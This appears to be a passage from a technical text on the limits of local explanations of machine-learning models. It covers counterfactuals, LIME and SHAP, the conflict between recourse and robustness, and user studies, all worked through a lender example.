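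DiCE also lets the user fix some features or restrict their ranges, and it reduces the number of changed features after the search. Giving diversity more weight can move the counterfactuals further from the input, so any of them may be much further away than the nearest possible one.

A set of counterfactuals gives more information about the neighbourhood than a single one. Mothilal and colleagues built a simple classifier from only the explained input and its counterfactuals. It gave each new input the decision of the closest of these examples. It imitated the original model near the explained input about as accurately as LIME did. But it had no examples from further away, and the test covered only nearby inputs.

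### Weak and strong counterfactuals

*Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a counterfactual as an instance with a different prediction, and then requires it to be a minimal change. A method can satisfy the first part without the second, so we need to distinguish two kinds of result:

- A weak counterfactual is any input x′ that the search has found to have a different decision from x.
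- A strong counterfactual is an x′ with a different decision, together with a proof that every input closer to x has the same decision as x.

The weak kind gives the decision at one further point, and the strong kind also gives it throughout a ball around x. For applicant a, the ball has a straight-line radius of 0.23 and contains about 0.9 percent of the population, all of whom the lender rejects. Applicant b is almost 14 times that distance from a. Neither kind gives the decisions for inputs beyond x′ or on the way to them. Even inside the ball, a strong counterfactual shows only that the output stays below 3.5, not how it varies.

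Most software returns weak counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues search by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the objective downhill. It can stop in a local minimum, a point better than its immediate surroundings but not the best overall. Suppose v is fixed at 0 and the search for a starts from u = 4. It will probably stop near u = 2.71, because that is the first point it reaches where the output is 3.5. The lender approves applicants just below that value, but a would have to raise u by 1.71 to follow this explanation, when 0.29 is enough.

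To reduce this risk, Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result. CFNOW, a method described in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), first looks for any point that changes the decision and then tries to improve it. Both approaches are more likely to find a near counterfactual, but neither guarantees that it is the nearest.

Becker, Burkart and colleagues, in *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to map the decisions across a whole region instead. Their program cuts the input space into boxes, queries random points in each box and labels the box if all the points receive the same decision. If they don't, it halves the box along every feature and repeats the test on the smaller boxes. It then looks for the closest box with a different label to find a counterfactual. The number of boxes produced by each split doubles with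 every added feature, reaching 4,096 at twelve features, and the method becomes impractical at around 12 to 15. It also can't guarantee strong counterfactuals, because random points can miss a small area inside a box where the decision is different.

### Several changes of the same size

When two changes tie for nearest, distance alone doesn't determine which one to give as the explanation. The lender rejects an applicant at (1.12, −0.2), who could get approval by raising either u or v by about 0.45. Both answers are equally correct, but an applicant who receives only one will probably think the other feature was fine.

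A tie also means that similar people can get different explanations. If the software reports the smallest single-feature change, an applicant at (1.10, −0.2) is told to raise u, and one at (1.14, −0.2) is told to raise v. Either change is open to either applicant, and the two differ in size by only about 0.02, but someone comparing the explanations might conclude that the lender judged the applicants on different grounds.

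Becker and colleagues expect equally good counterfactuals to be common, even after the software accounts for distance and practicality. Showing all of them gives a fuller picture, but it can confuse the user and may help someone extract information about the model. Choosing one requires a rule for ranking them. For a loan applicant, it seems reasonable to prefer the change that is easiest to make, but how easy a change is depends on the applicant, not on f.

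### Counterfactuals without support in the data

A classifier gives a decision for every input, including those unlike anything in its training data. It can therefore have small regions of approval that no real case supports, and a search for the nearest approved input may end in one.

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without crossing a decision boundary. To test this, they drew a ball around an input, just large enough to reach the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. They sampled points throughout the ball, kept those that the model put in the other class, and linked any that were close together. If a chain of these points led to a training example, they counted the points in it as justified. If no chain did, they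 extended the search beyond the ball.

In a two-dimensional demonstration in "The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability", a classifier with 98 percent accuracy on held-out data had an unjustified pocket close to the input being explained. The paper reports that the risk of unjustified counterfactuals was high on several datasets and that most leading methods didn't distinguish them from justified ones.

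An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model, which would give the other decision at that point. An auditor may be glad to find such a region. But a doctor who wants to know why a program made a diagnosis would learn little from a hypothetical patient who resembles no known case. Laugel and colleagues consider such an explanation potentially dangerous.

A justified counterfactual may not resemble the example that justifies it. In the lender's population, the approved applicants form a single connected region, so a path runs from a's counterfactual at (1.29, 0) to b without leaving that region. If b was in the training data and the approval was correct, b justifies that counterfactual, even though increasing u raises the output at one end of the path and lowers it at the other.

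### Small changes in the input

A search that follows slopes can reach different local minima from two nearly identical inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest model owner could exploit this to build a model that looks fair in an audit based on counterfactuals but makes approval much easier for one group. When two applicants are compared, the size of the change that the software reports for each may therefore reflect where the search happened to stop.

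Slack and colleagues tested several defences. Adding random noise to the starting point of the search removed most of the effect, but the model trained this way was less accurate, at about 75 percent instead of 81. Searching over fewer features and using a smaller model also helped. They call for explanations that are guaranteed to be optimal and for counterfactuals that are robust to small changes in the input. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) presents a version of DiCE designed for robustness.

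Guaranteeing that the counterfactual is the nearest one would solve part of the problem. If all features can change, moving the input by 0.1 would then change the distance to the nearest counterfactual by at most 0.1. Two similar applicants would always need changes of similar size, but those changes could still point in different directions. For example, a model might reject everyone inside a circle and approve everyone outside it. Two applicants just to the left and right of the centre would be very similar, but their shortest routes to approval would point in opposite directions, each away from the centre. At the exact centre, every point on the circle is equally near.

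### Why one explanation can't always be both useful and stable

The circle example comes from *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023). Recourse means a change that a person could make to get a better decision. The paper proves that explanations that offer recourse can't, in general, also be stable.

In this setting, a person can move at most a distance δ from x, and some measure determines which new outputs are good enough. An attribution gives one number per feature, and together these numbers define a direction in the input space. A counterfactual x′ counts as an attribution here because the difference x′ − x also has one number per feature. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards an input within reach that has a good enough output, whenever such an input exists. It is robust if it changes continuously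 with x.

The theorem is that there is always a continuous model f for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. This holds for any positive δ and any measure that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, under mild conditions that exclude trivial cases.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the proof with f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Moving left works for anyone with x up to 0.75, and moving right works for anyone with x of at least −0.75. Below −0.75 the attribution must be negative, because only moving left works. Above 0.75 it must be positive. If the attribution changes continuously, it has to pass through zero in between. But everyone in between has recourse, and an attribution of zero gives them no direction to move.

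The same conflict arises in the lender's model when approved applicants with v = 0 ask what would lose them the loan. Suppose they can change only u, by at most one unit. Below u = 1.71, only a decrease leads to rejection, and above 2.29, only an increase does. Between those values either change does, so a continuous attribution must again be zero for at least one applicant in that range, even though that applicant has two ways of losing the loan.

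Methods that are robust by design therefore fail to give recourse for some models. SmoothGrad, which averages a function's slope over random points near the input, gives 2x for the function x². This is zero at x = 0, even though moving in either direction would raise the output. Fokkema and colleagues found a similar failure in an experiment with a program that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and two gradient methods all gave uniform maps. Following them would brighten or darken the whole picture without improving the contrast, although darkening only the background would have helped.

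The theorem doesn't apply to every model. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then the nearest approved input is unique and changes continuously with the applicant's input. The lender's approved set is convex, so rejected applicants who can change both features get stable counterfactuals, as long as the software finds the true nearest point by straight-line distance. Approved applicants asking about the nearest rejection have no such guarantee, because the rejected region is not convex.

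Most practical models don't have convex approval regions, and Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to be common. Every input close to a tie, meaning an input with more than one nearest counterfactual, has a neighbour with a very different explanation. These inputs take up volume, even though the exact ties take up none in classification without constraints. If they had to give up one property, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, since the purpose of recourse is to help people change the decision.

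As another solution, they tentatively suggest returning all the directions that provide recourse instead of choosing one. In the lender's near-tie, the applicant at (1.10, −0.2) would learn that raising u by 0.47 or v by 0.48 is enough. For the applicant at (1.14, −0.2), the increases would be 0.43 and 0.41, so the two similar applicants would get similar explanations. DiCE's sets don't ensure this by themselves, because the user fixes their size in advance and the search starts from random points, so one applicant's set may lack an option that the other's includes.

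### Using b as the counterfactual for a

To compare a with b, one could skip the search and treat b as the counterfactual. This is legitimate because b has a different decision, which makes it a weak counterfactual for a. If b is a real applicant from the training data whom the model classified correctly, b is also a justified counterfactual in Laugel and colleagues' sense.

The resulting explanation is that a would have been approved with three more units of u and one more unit of v. This shows that the differences together are sufficient for approval, but not which of them matter. Two more queries to the lender's model show that the list can mislead. An applicant at (1, 1), with a's value of u and b's value of v, gets an output of 4 and passes. An applicant at (4, 0), with b's value of u and a's value of v, gets an output of 0 and fails. The increase in u, the larger of the two differences,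 was therefore unnecessary, and on its own it would have left a worse off.

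## Applying one input's explanation to another input

People who want to compare a with b often have only an explanation of a, or a separate explanation of each. Some multiply a's coefficients by the differences between the two files to see how much each difference contributed. Others subtract one list of coefficients from the other, or assume that the change that would have got a approved is the reason b was approved. Each shortcut gives the right answer for some models, but they all fail for the lender's model.

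### Multiplying a's slopes by the feature differences

Applicant b has three more units of u than a and one more of v. The local slopes at a are 2 for u and 1 for v, so multiplying each difference by its slope gives +6 points for u and +1 for v, a total of +7. The true difference in output is +1. With b's slopes, −3 and 4, the same calculation gives −9 for u and +4 for v, a total of −5. So u is the main reason for b's higher output according to a's slopes, but b's slopes imply that u lowers b's output enough to put it below a's.

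Adding 7 to a's output gives b a predicted output of 10, although nobody in the lender's population gets more than 9. At a fraction t of the way along the straight line from a to b, the output is 3 + 7t − 6t². The prediction is wrong because the slopes at a account for the 7t term but not the −6t² term.

| Share of the way from a to b | Output | Prediction from a's slopes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
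| 25% | 4.38 | 4.75 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 6.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 4.88 | 8.25 | 3.38 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 10.00 | 6.00 |

The output peaks 58 percent of the way along and then falls, while the prediction keeps rising.

The average of +7 and −5 is +1, which is exactly right, so averaging the two explanations might look like a general remedy. It works here because f is quadratic. The rate at which the output changes along the line falls steadily from 7 to −5, so the average of the two ends equals the average over the whole line. For other functions, averaging the ends is only an approximation, known in numerical analysis as the trapezoid rule. If φ(t) is the output at fraction t, the error is

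[φ(1) − φ(0)] − ½[φ′(0) + φ′(1)] = −φ‴(τ)/12

for some τ between 0 and 1. The third derivative φ‴ is zero for every quadratic, but generally not for other functions.

The wavy function used earlier to test LIME's kernel width, f(x) = 0.5x − sin(2x), shows how badly the average can fail. Its slope is −1.5 at both x = 0 and x = π. Both explanations, and so their average, predict that the output falls by 4.71 between the two inputs, but it rises by 1.57. Agreement between two local explanations is therefore no evidence that either holds between the two inputs.

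Even for the lender, the average is exact only if the slopes are taken at a and b. With binning turned off and other defaults unchanged, LIME's Python library samples around the population mean, and the kernel's weights move the samples' centre only part of the way to each applicant. The slopes it fits for a predict a difference of +5.16, and those it fits for b predict −0.51, giving an average of 2.33.

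### A bound on the error

The gradient of f at a point is the list of f's slopes there. Suppose the gradient changes by at most B for each unit of distance between two points, and let D be the distance from a to b. Three steps then give an upper limit on the error of the prediction from a's slopes.

1. At a fraction t of the way from a to b, the distance from a is tD, so the gradient there differs from a's by at most BtD.
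2. The output's rate of change with t is the gradient multiplied by the feature differences. It therefore differs from the rate that a's slopes imply by at most BtD × D = BtD².
3. Adding up these discrepancies from t = 0 to t = 1 gives at most BD²/2.

In symbols,

|f(b) − f(a) − ∇f(a)·(b − a)| ≤ (B/2)·D².

For the lender's model, B is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and D² is 10. The bound is therefore 12.1, about twice the actual error of 6. The bound is larger because it allows for the worst direction, in which u rises while v falls. Both u and v rise from a to b, and the slope along that line changes by only 1.2 per unit of distance.

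The possible error grows with the square of the distance from a. With B at 2.41, the bound guarantees that predictions from a's slopes are within half a point of the output only up to 0.64 units from a, and b is almost five times as far away. At b, the predicted difference is +7 and the error could be as large as 12.1, so the true difference could be anywhere between −5.1 and +19.1. B would have to be below 1.4 for the bound to show which applicant has the higher output.

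### Subtracting one list of coefficients from the other

The slopes are (2, 1) at a and (−3, 4) at b, so subtracting a's from b's gives (−5, 3). These numbers measure how much the output's sensitivity to each feature changes between a and b. They are not shares of the difference in output, so a reader can't conclude from them that u counted less for b, that v counted more, or that v explains the approval.

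The difference between two applicants' explanations can vary independently of the difference between their outputs. If the lender used the linear model 2u + v instead, a and b would have the same slopes, so subtracting one explanation from the other would give zero for both features, even though b's output would be 7 points higher than a's. The lender's actual model gives applicants at (1, 0) and (3, 0) the same output of 3, but their explanations differ, with slopes of (2, 1) and (−2, 3).

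Some people multiply each coefficient by the applicant's own feature value before subtracting. For a, this gives 2 for u and 0 for v, and for b it gives −12 and 4. The differences are −14 and +4, which add up to −10, although b's output is one point higher than a's. The missing 11 points are the difference between the intercepts. The flat approximation to f is 1 + 2u + v near a and 12 − 3u + 4v near b, and a reader who has only the coefficients can't see the 1 and the 12. In a linear model, the intercept is the same for everyone and cancels, so the subtraction gives the exact difference in output.

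Subtracting one list from the other is also a problem with LIME's default settings, because each coefficient refers to the applicant's own bin, so the two lists can be in different units.

A lender can use the difference between the slopes in the two lists to answer some questions, such as whether one more unit of u would help applicant a more than applicant b. This works as long as each list gives the local slopes at that applicant.

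### Reading a's counterfactual as the reason for b's approval

The smallest single-feature change that gets input a approved is raising u from 1 to 1.29. That threshold applies when a's other features are held fixed, so it doesn't establish that input b, whose u is 4, passed because its u is above 1.29.

This reading turns a statement about one altered file into a rule for everyone. A rule that a u of at least 1.29 leads to approval would be right for only 53 percent of the people it covers in the lender's population. It fails, for example, for an applicant with b's u and a's v, whose output is 0.

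If f never fell when either feature rose, b's approval would follow from the approval of a's counterfactual, because b has at least as much of both features as that counterfactual. A lender might have built the model to have this property, or might be able to prove it from the formula, but the counterfactual doesn't show whether it holds.

Even then, u might not be the reason for the different decisions, because b's higher v could have been enough on its own, as it is in the lender's model. The counterfactual for b comes closer to explaining the difference. It lowers v by 0.125, which shows that b's decision depends on its high v, and a's v is even lower than that reduced value.

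### When an explanation carries over

In a linear model, the slopes are the same everywhere and B is zero, so a's slopes predict b's output exactly. This works only if the explanation consists of those slopes. LIME's default coefficients compare bins, so multiplying them by feature differences gives the wrong answer even for a linear model. If a classifier's score is linear, its probability still usually curves as it approaches 0 or 1, so only the score's slopes can be applied to b.

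Many neural networks are piecewise linear. Each unit outputs zero until its weighted input becomes positive, after which its output rises in proportion to that input. As long as the same units are active, the network's score is a linear function of the input, so the input space divides into pieces, each with its own slopes. If a and b activate the same units, a's slopes give the exact difference between their scores. Checking whether they do requires access to the network's inner workings, and two real inputs to a large network will usually lie in different pieces.

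The slopes jump between pieces, so there is no finite B and the squared bound doesn't apply, but a weaker one does. If no gradient along the line from a to b differs from the gradient at a by more than G, the error is at most G times the distance between a and b.

For a smooth model, one input's slopes can reasonably be applied to another when B is known to be small enough for the distance between them and the precision required. B can come from sources such as the model's formula or a constraint imposed during training. Measuring gradients at a sample of points gives only a lower bound on B, because the sample may miss a sharp bend.

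Someone who can query the model can also check the surrogate's fidelity at b. LIME's surrogate for a, with samples spread by one unit in each direction, gives 9 at b, where the model gives 4, so a single query is enough to reject the surrogate at b.

A surrogate that passes this check may still be misleading. Consider three planes that match the lender's outputs at both a and b:

| Slope of u | Slope of v | Credit to u's difference | Credit to v's difference |
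|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1/3 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | +3 | −2 |

All three match the model exactly at a and b, but they split the difference in output between the features in contradictory ways. The mixed applicants at (1, 1) and (4, 0) have outputs of 4 and 0. A plane that matches those outputs and a's gives b an output of 1 instead of 4, so no linear surrogate can reproduce all four outputs. A sound check therefore has to include b as well as inputs that lie between a and b or combine their features.

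### How far local regressions miss the flip point

White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, measured how well local regressions extrapolate to the nearest inputs at which a real classifier changes its decision. They changed one feature of an input in small steps, held the others fixed, and recorded the value at which the decision flipped. They then used the regression to estimate that value, and called the difference between the two values the counterfactual fidelity error. In the lender's model, a's output has to rise by 0.5 to flip the decision and the slope of u is 2, so the estimated flip point is u = 1.25. The true flip point is 1.29, so the error is 0.04.

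CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression) corrects LIME in several ways. It generates 50,000 random inputs and keeps about 200 that lie near the one being explained. It selects them to spread evenly across bands of predicted probability, which puts points on both sides of the decision boundary.

An earlier version of the paper (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) makes this criticism of LIME's kernel. CLEAR's regression can include squared features and products of two features, and it must pass through the model's actual output for the explained input. CLEAR can also add the true flip points to the data, giving each ten times the weight of an ordinary sample.

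The test used five public datasets. The classifier was a support vector machine for Iris and a neural network for each of the others. White and d'Avila Garcez explained 100 inputs from each dataset and repeated every experiment 20 times with new samples. They gave LIME 15,000 samples, turned off its binning and tried several kernel widths. The table shows the percentage of flip points that each method placed within 0.25 of the true value, measured on rescaled features.

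| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR without flip points in its data | CLEAR with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 26 | 80 | 80 |
| Iris (flower species) | 30 | 80 | 99.8 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 20 | 57 | 77 |
| Credit (card default) | 12 | 39 | 55 |
| Breast (cancer diagnosis) | 14 | 54 | 81 |

On average, about one in five of LIME's estimated flip points fell within the tolerance, compared with about three in five of CLEAR's when its regression was not fitted to the true flip points. Adding those points to the fit raised CLEAR's share further, but partly because the regression was then scored on points it had been fitted to.

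LIME's surrogates did well on more familiar measures. On the credit data, their adjusted R² averaged about 0.7 and they gave the right class for more than 94 percent of the test inputs, yet they located only 12 percent of the flip points. CLEAR had the same problem in one experiment on Adult, where the regression didn't have to pass through the explained input. The average adjusted R² was 0.97, but only 59 percent of the flip points were within the tolerance. A good average fit to the samples is therefore weak evidence of a small error at any one input, even one at the edge of the neighbourhood.

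The 2019 version reports on a patient whom the model gave a 0.72 probability of diabetes. On the rescaled features, the patient's glucose would have to fall from 0.24 to −1.08 to change the classification, but the regression estimated that a fall to −0.72 would be enough. At that level, the patient would still be classified as diabetic. The regression also underestimated the changes needed in body mass index and age.

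Ribeiro and colleagues didn't design LIME to find flip points, but White and d'Avila Garcez argue that a satisfactory explanation has to include what would happen if things had been different. In any case, someone who uses LIME's coefficients to predict another applicant's output extrapolates in the same way, usually over a longer distance and with several features changing at once.

### What people infer about other inputs

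Several studies show that people carry explanations over in these ways. In *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), nine people without machine-learning training examined a neural network's score for a credit card applicant called Alex. They saw SHAP attributions, a counterfactual, and curves showing how Alex's score would change as each feature varied with the others fixed. The interviewers then asked them to predict a second applicant's score from Alex's explanations alone. All nine assumed that the trends and slopes in Alex's curves applied to other applicants.

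Participants also drew conclusions that the explanations of Alex's score did not support. Seven treated the features in the counterfactual as the most important for the original score. Four used the sign and size of a feature's SHAP attribution to predict the effect of changing that feature. One of these four reasoned that features with negative contributions must have values that were too low.

Xuan and colleagues also treat it as legitimate to read the effects of changes to several features off the curves and add them up. This is correct only if the features don't interact. In the lender's model, a's curves show that raising u to 4 changes the output by −3 and raising v to 1 changes it by +1. Adding both changes to a's output gives 1 for b, but the model's output for b is 4.

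In a preliminary study for *Transferable XAI* (2026), 16 university students used explanations from one prediction task while working on another. One described mentally multiplying the new case's attributes by the factors from the earlier task. This is the same calculation as multiplying a's slopes by b's features, except that the student's factors came from a different model.

How often such predictions are right depends on the model and on how willing people are to abstain. Readers can't tell from a linear explanation which other inputs it applies to, a problem that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) call unclear coverage in *Anchors*. They first simulated a user who applied each LIME explanation to every input in a test set, regardless of distance. Across three datasets and three types of model, the simulated user's predictions were right 66 to 81 percent of the time. Even for logistic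 regression, which has a linear score, they were right only 77 to 81 percent of the time.

They then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw model predictions, first without explanations and then with one or two, and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They were told to predict only when very confident and could answer "I don't know". Some saw LIME explanations and others saw anchors, which are rules that state when the prediction almost always stays the same. The following results are for one explanation. "Answered" is the share of inputs students made predictions for, and "correct" is the share of those predictions that were right.

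| Task | No explanation: answered / correct | LIME: answered / correct | Anchor: answered / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80% / 55% | 89% / 68% | 43% / 100% |
| Reoffending | 64% / 83% | 55% / 98% | 25% / 98% |
| Questions about image 1 | 40% / 62% | 72% / 58% | 32% / 93% |
| Questions about image 2 | 31% / 68% | 54% / 76% | 27% / 99% |

The danger is clearest with the first image, where students given a LIME explanation answered many more questions but were right slightly less often. Their wrong answers rose from roughly 15 percent of all questions to 30 percent. On the reoffending task, a second LIME explanation reduced the share of correct predictions from 98 to 73 percent. However, LIME helped with the income task, and the groups were small. Anchors gave more reliable predictions largely because students could tell when a rule didn't apply, but this meant they left most inputs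 unanswered.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) didn't let participants abstain. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates, who worked with film reviews or with records from the Adult income dataset. In a forward test, the students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In a counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an altered version of an input, before and after seeing the explanation for the original input. The researchers balanced the questions so that guessing the true label wouldn't help.

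LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 points either way. On the film reviews, the gain was only 1 point, which is indistinguishable from no effect. A method that showed the steps from an input to a counterfactual made no clear difference in either test. For altered inputs, the only clear gain, of about 10 points, came from a method that showed a similar known case. Hase and Bansal urge caution because their confidence intervals are wide. They also made 20 comparisons, and chance alone would make about one look significant.

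In one of their examples, a linear explanation fails on an altered text. The model rated a review positive, and LIME gave small weights to five of its words, including "bittersweet", "rich" and "human". Replacing those three with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" turned the rating negative, and a reader would have had no reason to expect this from the small weights. After participants saw explanations from the various methods, they predicted the change in only 7 of 13 responses.

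People also have trouble judging how far their understanding extends. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction, and found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate guesses about the model's output on the altered input.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues studied this overconfidence in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They showed people a table of 16 loan requests, with the predicted default risk for each request and a SHAP attribution for each feature. Forty participants worked with a moderator and 107 worked alone online. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 several times, and answered eight questions about its predictions for other requests.

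The online group's average rating rose from 4.33 to 4.75 when they received the explanations. It was still 4.63 after the test, but fell to 3.64 once they saw their results. They had answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, against 1.86 expected from guessing. The moderated group answered 2.85 correctly, and its average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.73 over the session. The results show that people who had studied the explanations overestimated what they could predict. Since nobody took the test without explanations, the study can't show how much the explanations improved the predictions.

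Chromik and colleagues also asked six participants to think aloud. The participants often compared pairs of loan requests to understand the differences. Some assumed that a feature's effect always ran in one direction, and called the model's behaviour illogical when they found a case that contradicted this. Someone with the same assumption would probably call the lender's model illogical too, because more u helps a and hurts b.

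Explanations that are easy to understand may encourage such mistakes. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*) tested whether 200 online participants could distinguish what an explanation conveyed from what it left unspecified. Participants understood feature importance and pictures of the decision surface better than counterfactuals, but were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from the first two. Those who drew such conclusions tended to be more confident than those who recognised the limits.

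In the 2026 interviews, giving participants more explanations didn't reliably correct their errors. Those who saw all three explanations of Alex together often kept relying on the one they liked best, and took any agreement with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that supplied the appropriate explanation on request didn't correct earlier misreadings either. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a second chatbot that first tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question, then provides one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

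## What has been proved about information beyond the neighbourhood

The lender example covers only one model and one pair of applicants, a and b. A better explanation method or a simpler model might let someone apply a's explanation to b. Several groups have studied this mathematically and found that what a local explanation establishes about other inputs depends on what the reader already knows about the model and on how much of the population the neighbourhood contains.

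### Eight methods and their neighbourhoods

LIME, Shapley values and gradient methods have different origins and often disagree about the same prediction. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight such methods have the same form. Each finds the linear function g that is closest to the model f over some neighbourhood of the explained input x. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in whether g has to match f's outputs or its slopes.

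| Method | Neighbourhood of x | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | Gaussian samples around x | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian samples around x | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the spread shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The line from an all-zero input to x | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The end of that line, next to x | Slopes |
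| LIME | Copies of x with some features switched off, weighted by an exponential kernel | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | The same copies, with weights from Shapley values | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Copies of x that single out one feature at a time | Outputs |

Some popular methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, don't fit this scheme. LIME fits it only loosely when its surrogate takes ones and zeros but f takes real numbers, because the two functions then have different inputs. Han and colleagues also note that, as far as they know, LIME software doesn't set aside samples to test the surrogate, so the surrogate may overfit when there are few samples.

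A "no free lunch" theorem follows from this common form. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve when approximating the model over the whole input space. However well an explanation g fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d. This is because g is linear, so its worst error over the whole input space is at least d, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains the input where that error occurs.

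For the lender's population, d is 7.03 points, so every plane is wrong by at least that much for at least one applicant. The plane that touches f at a, 1 + 2u + v, is wrong by 20 points for an applicant at (5, −1), where it gives 10 and the model's output is −10.

But the theorem doesn't identify the inputs where g fails, and one such input is enough to satisfy it. Applicant b could have been an input where a's plane works. For example, an applicant at (3, 2) is 2.83 units from a, almost as far away as b, and a's plane gives the correct output, 9. The plane is also exact for every applicant with u = 1 or v = u − 1. For a linear model, d is zero and the theorem has no consequences.

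Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first specifying a neighbourhood. Someone comparing two inputs therefore needs to choose a neighbourhood that suits the comparison, because the default settings of explanation software are not designed for it.

### What an explanation rules out

Han and colleagues start from a known f and look for inputs where g fails. Someone who receives an explanation instead knows g and wants to learn about f. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what this person can conclude.

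Günther and colleagues begin their definition with the class of functions f that the reader considers possible beforehand. Seeing the output at x rules out every function that has a different output there. Seeing the explanation may also rule out functions that would have received a different explanation at x. They call the explanation trivial if it rules out no further functions. An explanation that only repeats the output is trivial, and so is a plausible story that the provider made up without looking at the model.

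An explanation can rule out some functions and still be useless. Suppose the reader knows that f is a small decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups by a few yes/no tests and gives every input in a group the same output. Its slopes are zero everywhere except at the cuts between groups. An explanation that shows slopes of zero at x therefore rules out only the few trees with a cut exactly at x.

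Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the functions that remain possible form a less complex set than before. They measure complexity by Rademacher complexity, which learning theorists use to describe how flexible a set of functions is. In plain words:

1. Draw n random inputs from the population.
2. Toss a coin for each one to label it +1 or −1.
3. Find the function in the set whose outputs best match these meaningless labels, and score it by the average of label times output.
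4. Average the score over many repetitions.

If outputs are between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels scores 1. A set containing only one function scores 0, because the coin is as likely to land against that function as in its favour. When the score is close to 1, knowing that f belongs to the set gives almost no information about its output for a randomly chosen person.

If the reader knows that f is linear, f's output and slopes at a determine the whole function, so the score drops to zero.

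### Altering a function around one point

Now suppose the reader knows only that f is differentiable, meaning that it has no jumps or sharp corners, and that its outputs lie between −1 and 1. Günther and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that slopes are then not informative, whatever the model and the explained input. The proof shows that the explanation doesn't lower the score for any draw of inputs and coin tosses:

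1. Take the function that best matches the random labels among those with the right output at x.
2. None of the n random inputs will coincide with x, except with probability zero, so there is a small ball around x that contains none of them.
3. Inside this ball, bend the function so that it keeps its output at x but has the same slopes there as f.
4. The bent function is now consistent with the explanation. Since nothing has changed outside the ball, it matches the random labels exactly as well as before.

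We can do the same with the lender's formula. For applicants at a distance D of less than r = 0.01 from a, add the term

−4(u − 1)(1 − D²/r²)²,

and leave everyone else's output as it is. The output at a is still 3, and nobody's output changes by more than about 0.011 points. Only about one applicant in 57,000 is affected. But the slope of u at a goes from 2 to −2, so an explanation based on slopes would now indicate that more u hurts a.

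We can also add a narrow spike at b without changing the formula near a. This can give b any output while keeping a's output and slopes the same. If every differentiable function is possible, a's explanation is therefore consistent with any output at b. It is also consistent with any outputs at (1, 1) and (4, 0), the two mixed applicants whose outputs show which feature differences matter between a and b.

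Adding b's explanation to a's doesn't solve this. Günther and colleagues point out that their negative results extend to any number of explanations. With slopes, this is because one can bend the function around each explained input separately and leave it free everywhere in between.

### What the reader has to know about the model

Slopes become informative if the reader can rule out such spikes. The table lists some of the cases that Günther and colleagues settle, including the counterfactual ones discussed below.

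| Explanation at x | What the reader knows about f | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | Linear, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| Slopes | Differentiable and within a small distance ε of a linear function | No |
| Slopes | Differentiable | No |
| Slopes | Slopes are bounded | No |
| Slopes | Slopes are bounded, and so is the rate at which they change | Yes |
| Slopes, with a guarantee of stability around x | Slopes are bounded | Yes |
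| Weak counterfactual | Continuous, differentiable or a tree of any depth | No |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of limited depth | Yes |
| Strong counterfactual | Continuous, differentiable or a tree of any depth | Yes |

The second row shows that a model can be simple overall and still have uninformative slopes. The earlier example, 0.5x − sin(2x), is like this because it never differs from the straight line 0.5x by more than 1. Its slope at any one point mostly reflects the wave, so a reader who knew only that slope would learn little about the line.

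Bounding the slopes alone isn't enough, because a tiny spike can still be steep. The spike added near a has a slope of −4 at its centre, which might well be within the bound. But within the spike's radius of 0.01, the altered model's slopes change by up to about 3,200 per unit of distance, compared with at most 2.41 in the original. A bound on that rate, the quantity B from the earlier error bound, excludes the spike (Proposition 6).

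Proposition 9 gets the same result by adding information to the explanation instead of making an assumption about the model. The provider reports the slopes at x along with a radius r and a number δ, and guarantees that within r of x the slopes change by at most δ per unit of distance. This guarantee in effect supplies B for a ball around x, and it makes the explanation informative even if the reader knows only that slopes are bounded.

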